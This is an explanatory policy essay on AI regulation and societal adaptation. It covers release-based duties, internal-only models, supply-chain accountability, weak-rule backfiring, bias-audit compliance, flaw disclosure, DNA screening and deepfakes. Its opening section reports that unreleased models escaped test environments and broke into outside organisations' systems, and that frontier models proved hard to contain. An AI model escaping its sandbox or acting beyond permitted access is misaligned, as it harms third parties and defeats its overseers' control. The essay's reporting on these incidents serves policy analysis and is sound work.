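Many of these duties begin when a developer releases a model. The EU's duties for general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the EU market, and California requires a public report on a new model when the developer deploys it. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did, they could use such a model for years to write software and design its successors without triggering a duty tied to release. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

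California's law partly closes this gap. Large developers must cover internal use in their safety frameworks and regularly send state officials a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. Officials still must rely on the developer's own assessment, so the whistleblower protections matter more for internal models than for public ones, which outsiders can test.

The EU AI Act's reach over testing before release is in dispute. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to news reports collected by Cen and colleagues. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of tests and into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report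 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

The exemption makes sense for experiments in a sealed laboratory, where a developer can find dangerous behaviour before customers do. It is harder to defend once an agent is acting on a third party's computer. There is still a plausible legal argument that it applies, because the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agent to escape. Laws against hacking may not cover the escape either, since they generally require a person who intended to break in.

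Another passage, in the Act's preamble, excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a company's code probably wouldn't meet that condition. This may give the Commission a better argument than where a test took place, although a preamble guides how a law is interpreted and doesn't create duties.

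### Who can see what

A duty to prevent harm is only useful if someone can foresee the harm. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little about the rest of its supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon".

In the hospital example, the developer may know that the software firm is a customer but not that doctors use the product at night, when no specialist is there to check its suggestions. The hospital knows this, but it doesn't know how the developer trained the model or which patients the training data left out. The software firm knows a little about both ends. A good risk assessment needs all of this information, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody has enough knowledge or control to produce one. They also doubt that risk management is a suitable basis for law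 here. That seems too strong for a chain of three parties who can talk to one another, but it is more convincing for a chain of ten.

A system prompt is text that an organisation places ahead of the user's request to steer the model's answers. Each organisation in the chain can add its own, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that deployers and users often don't know what the others have added. If the developer used its prompt to tell the model to be brief, and the software firm used its own to tell the model to mention only likely diagnoses, the hospital might get answers that leave out a rare but dangerous disease, even though neither supplier had made an obvious mistake.

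Reed and colleagues see the same difficulty for any regulated business that buys AI. Suppliers may keep known risks confidential, may not realise that they have created a risk, or may each supply a part that is safe until someone combines it with the others. Agents make this worse because the user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. Having a person approve each action helps, but staff who approve hundreds of good suggestions may stop reading them carefully. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated business primarily responsible and add duties for suppliers based on what each knew and could have prevented. Their proposal resembles the least-cost avoider principle but divides responsibility instead of assigning it to the single best party.

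An outsider can't easily reconstruct the chain either. Cen and colleagues' map is probably the best public attempt, but it leaves out private contracts, and about 80% of its relationships in any given month appear in only one document. When the researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand, 45 were fully correct, one had the wrong status and four had sources they could no longer check. The relationships on the map are therefore fairly accurate, but it would probably miss a contract between a small software firm and one hospital, which is the kind of link an investigator would need after an injury. The map also shows that OpenAI has about 850 organisations up to two steps downstream, counting only publicly reported supplies of goods and services.

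Regulators can make somewhat more of the supply chain visible to the companies in it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest know-your-customer checks, through which a provider would learn what its customers intend to do, and technical records of where data goes. However, the checks reveal only one or two steps of the chain, and a description of a model goes out of date when the developer updates the model. Contracts could require more disclosure, but large providers usually offer small customers standard terms that disclaim responsibility for what happens through the service.

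Visibility also affects what an injured patient can obtain afterwards. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The hospital can stop the harm by switching the system off. Correcting the fault may require the software firm or even the developer, who might have thousands of other customers and little reason to hurry for this one. A patient can get compensation without understanding the whole chain, as long as they can find someone who has to pay. A court can then leave the hospital and its suppliers to argue about who should bear the cost, which they are better placed than the patient to work out.

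### How a weak rule can backfire

Since developers are few and powerful and most harm occurs further down the chain, a government might decide to regulate only the firms that adapt models to particular uses. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that this can make products less safe. Their model has a generalist that builds the technology and a specialist that adapts it, like the developer and the software firm in the hospital example. They act in a fixed order:

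1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the specialist's product, the generalist's model or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist chooses how safe to make its model and pays for that.
4. The specialist adds as much safety as it likes, pays for what it adds and sells the product.

If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue is r times the final level of safety, s. The generalist receives a share d of the revenue and brings safety up to g, at a cost of a × g². The specialist raises it from g to s, at a cost of b × (s − g)². The profits are:

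- Generalist: d × r × s − a × g²
- Specialist: (1 − d) × r × s − b × (s − g)²

Without regulation, the generalist contributes dr/2a and the specialist adds (1 − d)r/2b. If r, a and b all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50.

If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, the product becomes less safe, even though it already exceeded that level. Before the rule, the specialist would have added 0.25 whatever the generalist did, so a generalist that cut its own effort got a less safe product and less revenue. After the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.49 to sell anything. The generalist can therefore spend nothing on safety, and the specialist does all the safety work, stops at the legal minimum and keeps almost no profit.

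The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to several rules, keeping the equal split.

| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | Under 0.01 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
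| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and the loss is greatest near the bottom of that range. A lower minimum has no effect, because the generalist would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A minimum above 0.50 raises safety but leaves the specialist worse off. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that leaves both firms a share, some weak rule backfires. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms could invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist.

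Regulating both firms can leave both better off, as in the last row. They would not reach this result on their own, because once the generalist has invested, the specialist earns more by adding less than it promised. A legal minimum makes the promise believable. This might be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation, although they may also have reasons that reflect less well on them.

The proof assumes, plausibly, that each further gain in safety costs a firm more than the last. It also assumes perfect enforcement, which is implausible, and customers who pay more for a safer product. The most doubtful assumption is that the specialist can make up for any safety the generalist leaves out. A software firm often can't detect a flaw in the underlying model, let alone repair it, so it might have to abandon the product or pretend to comply. The analysis also includes only one generalist.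 Competition would weaken the effect, since a specialist could leave a careless generalist for a better one.

Nobody has measured this effect in a real market, so it is a reason for caution about rules that bind only the firms at the end of the chain, but not evidence against regulating those firms. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem on paper by giving duties to both developers and downstream firms. Until December 2027, however, its duties fall mostly on developers. Laufer and colleagues find that this arrangement can still improve safety slightly.

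### Do deployers comply?

New York City has a fairly weak rule that applies only to deployers. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and races. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit, and a first violation carries a fine of at most $500.

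For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. Still, if only one in five of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, 18 audits would mean that fewer than a quarter of those employers had complied.

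The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had mostly waited for complaints and received very few, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

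These figures come from one city and one unusually weak law, so they are a poor guide to how hospitals will behave under the AI Act. Hospitals already deal with inspectors, and the software firm will need an assessment before it can sell its product. The more general problem is that New York let employers decide whether the duty applied to them and kept no list of the tools in use, so officials had nothing to compare the published audits with. The EU nearly made a similar mistake. The Commission proposed that providers who judged their own systems not to be high-risk should no longer have to register them in a database, but the Parliament and the member states refused, so registration is still required.

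## Protections that work once a capability is widespread

Legal duties do little against an anonymous person who runs a downloaded model. Some protections work without reaching that person or the model, by fixing the weakness the model would exploit, guarding a physical step it can't replace, or limiting the damage afterwards.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "adaptation" for such protections, which reduce the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. The equivalent in climate policy is preparing for a hotter planet, as distinct from cutting emissions. Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to matter more as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million worth of computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a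 tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

Their framework sorts protections by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence stops the attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away their passwords. The company can keep staff contact details private (avoidance) and require a second employee to approve access to sensitive files (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't tell which stolen documents are real (remedy). These measures work equally well whichever model the criminal uses.

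The threat of punishment also counts as avoidance. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and don't say how well each one works.

### Buying time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that restricting access to dangerous AI is mainly useful for buying time. She says a government can follow the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to keep terrorists from getting help with attacking a power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

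Nuclear controls have been easier to enforce because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Even so, they took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Toner calls the time between a leading model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments could help the operators of power grids and hospitals improve their security, get defensive tools into common use and plan how to recover from a large attack. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous abilities earlier. For hacking, the best open-weight models are currently about four to seven months behind closed ones.

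One objection to relying on these protections is that some harms arrive faster than society can prepare for them. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers, and that some damage from AI might be irreversible. Toner accepts much of this, noting that several threats could arrive at once and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. If AI advances very quickly, Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances".

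This reply supports longer delays for abilities that take a long time to defend against, such as attacking the control systems of water plants, but it doesn't make permanent restriction more practical. A delay does little good if nobody uses it to prepare. Toner's argument covers misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work for those.

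### From a flaw to an installed fix

Fixing software flaws is the best-measured form of defence. Someone finds a possible flaw, checks that it is real and reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then write and release a fix, which protects only the users who install it.

Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for most of these steps, covering flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software since November 2025.

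| Step, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fix released | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Unknown |

The steps in the table don't always follow in order, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, some without outside review. Still, reporting and fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. Maintainers had released fixes for only about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic had many confirmed flaws it didn't yet have the capacity to report.

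The security firm VulnCheck is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger listed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

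Of the 4,866 flaws that might appear to be open, about 400 have probably been fixed already. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's data and found that 217 flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger, while maintainers have released fixes for 629, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the sharp tone of its analysis.

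VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker. The ledger's duplicates rose from two to about 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase shows that Claude often reported the same flaw more than once. That wastes maintainers' time, but it doesn't support VulnCheck's inference that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

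Checking these reports burdens maintainers, however. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 that he assessed or published, VulnCheck counted 19 that weren't security flaws, six that were minor and nine that were still undecided. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total, and their figure includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The curl results don't establish how accurate the other reports are, but results like these might lead a maintainer to stop reading them.

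Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every finding and includes in each report a demonstration that the maintainer can repeat. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This sample is small and self-reported, and the projects may have been easier to deal with.

Anthropic's counts also leave out flaws that large companies find and fix in their own products. In an early update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Companies with paid security teams can probably use a few months' warning much better than volunteers can.

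### What the exploitation figures show

The number of publicly recorded flaws passed 100,000 for 2026 on 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count of 100,222 and another tracker's count of 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Attackers are known to have used about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and this share has stayed stable.

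The number of recorded software flaws can rise without software becoming less safe. Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and finding one makes software safer if people then fix it. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, adds that more organisations can now issue the official numbers that identify flaws, which raises the count for reasons unrelated to security. It therefore does not report exploited flaws as a share of recorded ones.

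A stable percentage is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. If 1.4% of 48,150 flaws were exploited in 2025, that is about 670. At the same rate, 100,222 flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones. Other counts of exploited flaws are much lower because they use different definitions and periods.

| Source | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
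|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's 1.4% share applied to its total | To 13 November | About 1,400 |
| Zero Day Clock, flaws newly listed as exploited | First eight months | 674 |
| Google, flaws both disclosed and exploited | First eight months | 141 |

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 127 such flaws in all of 2025, so the monthly rate has risen by about two-thirds. None of these sources gives the number of victims, so a flaw that attackers used once against an obscure program counts the same as one used against thousands of hospitals.

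Whether a flaw is known to be exploited also depends on who is looking for attacks. OpenEMR is a free medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the system in seven countries after publishing a batch of its flaws on 8 November. Attacks on five of those flaws began within 24 hours, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. Yet in early December, the US government's list of exploited flaws included no OpenEMR flaws.

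The OpenEMR attacks also show that publishing a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study published fixes than to look for unknown flaws, and an open-weight model has already turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. Defenders may therefore have much less time to install a fix than the months by which open models trail closed ones.

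Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, the expected number would be about six. Private reporting may have given maintainers a head start on fixing the flaws, but the difference is too small to prove it.

### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem exploitable. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to help build working attacks on two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, and reported them privately. Leaving the bugs unfixed was reasonable in 2024 but had become dangerous by 2026. Preparing for more capable AI therefore includes rechecking old bugs that once looked harmless.

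The maintainers released fixes on 21 October, but secrecy had not lasted until then. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October. Mass activity began shortly after the release.

By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's decoys and network sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also describes a researcher who recorded 35 successful attacks on deliberately vulnerable decoys. There was no known mass exploitation. One security company linked a break-in at a European government agency to the PHP2Shell flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm the link.

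Many people were trying the attack, but the number of requests doesn't measure how many succeeded. The 35 successes prove that an attack could work under favourable conditions. The absence of reported victims is harder to interpret, because organisations may not notice a break-in for months. Fast patching probably helped, but it can't fully explain that absence. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, and many servers still run outdated versions. If a reliable attack had been widely available, those servers should have been easy victims. The difficulty of building one probably protected them, at least for the first week.

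That protection may not last. One security firm reportedly has an unpublished attack that works on ordinary server settings. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that could reopen the same route. By December people were arguing over whether the industry had overreacted, a question *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) raises, though an emergency response that works will often look excessive afterwards.

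Paying for software maintenance is a comparatively cheap protection. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the PHP project has only one full-time employee. Where no fix exists, an organisation can still replace the old software, disconnect the server or keep backups that an attacker can't reach. Backups help it recover from an attack, even one that uses a flaw nobody has found yet.

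### Screening DNA orders

In biology, defenders can also control access to physical materials, because someone who learns from a model how to make a dangerous virus or toxin still has to obtain the material. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it, so these companies are well placed to notice a dangerous order. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that a model running on local hardware leaves no provider to detect misuse, so this safeguard matters more as models spread.

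Companies that screen their orders usually check two things:

1. Software compares the requested DNA with sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert judges whether the order is a real concern, because many harmless genes resemble dangerous ones.
2. The company checks who the customer is, whether they belong to a genuine institution and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. It can refuse the order or alert the authorities.

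Screening the sequences people order and the customers who order them is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it denies an attacker something the plan requires. The two checks complement each other because a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order a dangerous sequence, while a customer with a false identity is suspicious whatever they order.

AI can weaken the first check by designing proteins that the software may not recognize but that might still function like known proteins of concern. In a study published in Science in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 such proteins, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs. Detection was unreliable, and one program missed most of the variants. After software updates, the programs caught on average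 about 97% of the variants judged most likely to keep their original function.

The screening community had time to prepare, and used it successfully, because the researchers disclosed the weakness to them before publishing it. But nobody made the proteins for the study, so how many would have worked is unknown. The 97% figure also applies only to the design tools the team tested, and newer ones may require further updates. Even perfect screening software would protect only against orders placed with companies that use it.

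Governments have been slow to require screening. A 2024 US framework required it only for DNA bought with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory rules in December 2025. Many large companies screen voluntarily, but this puts them at a disadvantage, since screening costs money and a refused customer can try a competitor. This is a good reason to make screening compulsory for all sellers, preferably in many countries at once.

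Screening can't stop a natural outbreak or an attacker who obtains material some other way. Toner suggests preparing for those too, with better disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and medicines that work against many viruses. Toner isn't a biosecurity expert and presents these measures only as examples, but they are useful even if nobody ever attempts an AI-assisted attack.

### Payment firms and sexual deepfakes

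Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos of real people naked or in sexual situations, usually made without their consent. Anyone with a suitable home computer can make them using published image models, so the ability is already widespread. Websites that share the tools still need hosting and often a way to take payments, so hosting companies and payment processors have some leverage over them.

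In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable models adapted to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people.

The ban removed a very large, searchable collection from the site, but copies remained on users' computers. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. If the Oxford count is a fair guide to what Civitai removed, about one in seven had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. Others may have reappeared elsewhere or stayed in private collections.

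These figures measure how easy the models were to find, not how many deepfakes people made before and after the ban. The case also shows that payment pressure works on a business that wants to accept cards but hardly affects someone who gives the files away.

For victims of sexual deepfakes, removing the images can matter more than removing the tools that make them. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove sexual images shared without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. This remedy works regardless of which model made the image. But the victim first has to discover the image, and 48 hours is long enough for others to copy it.
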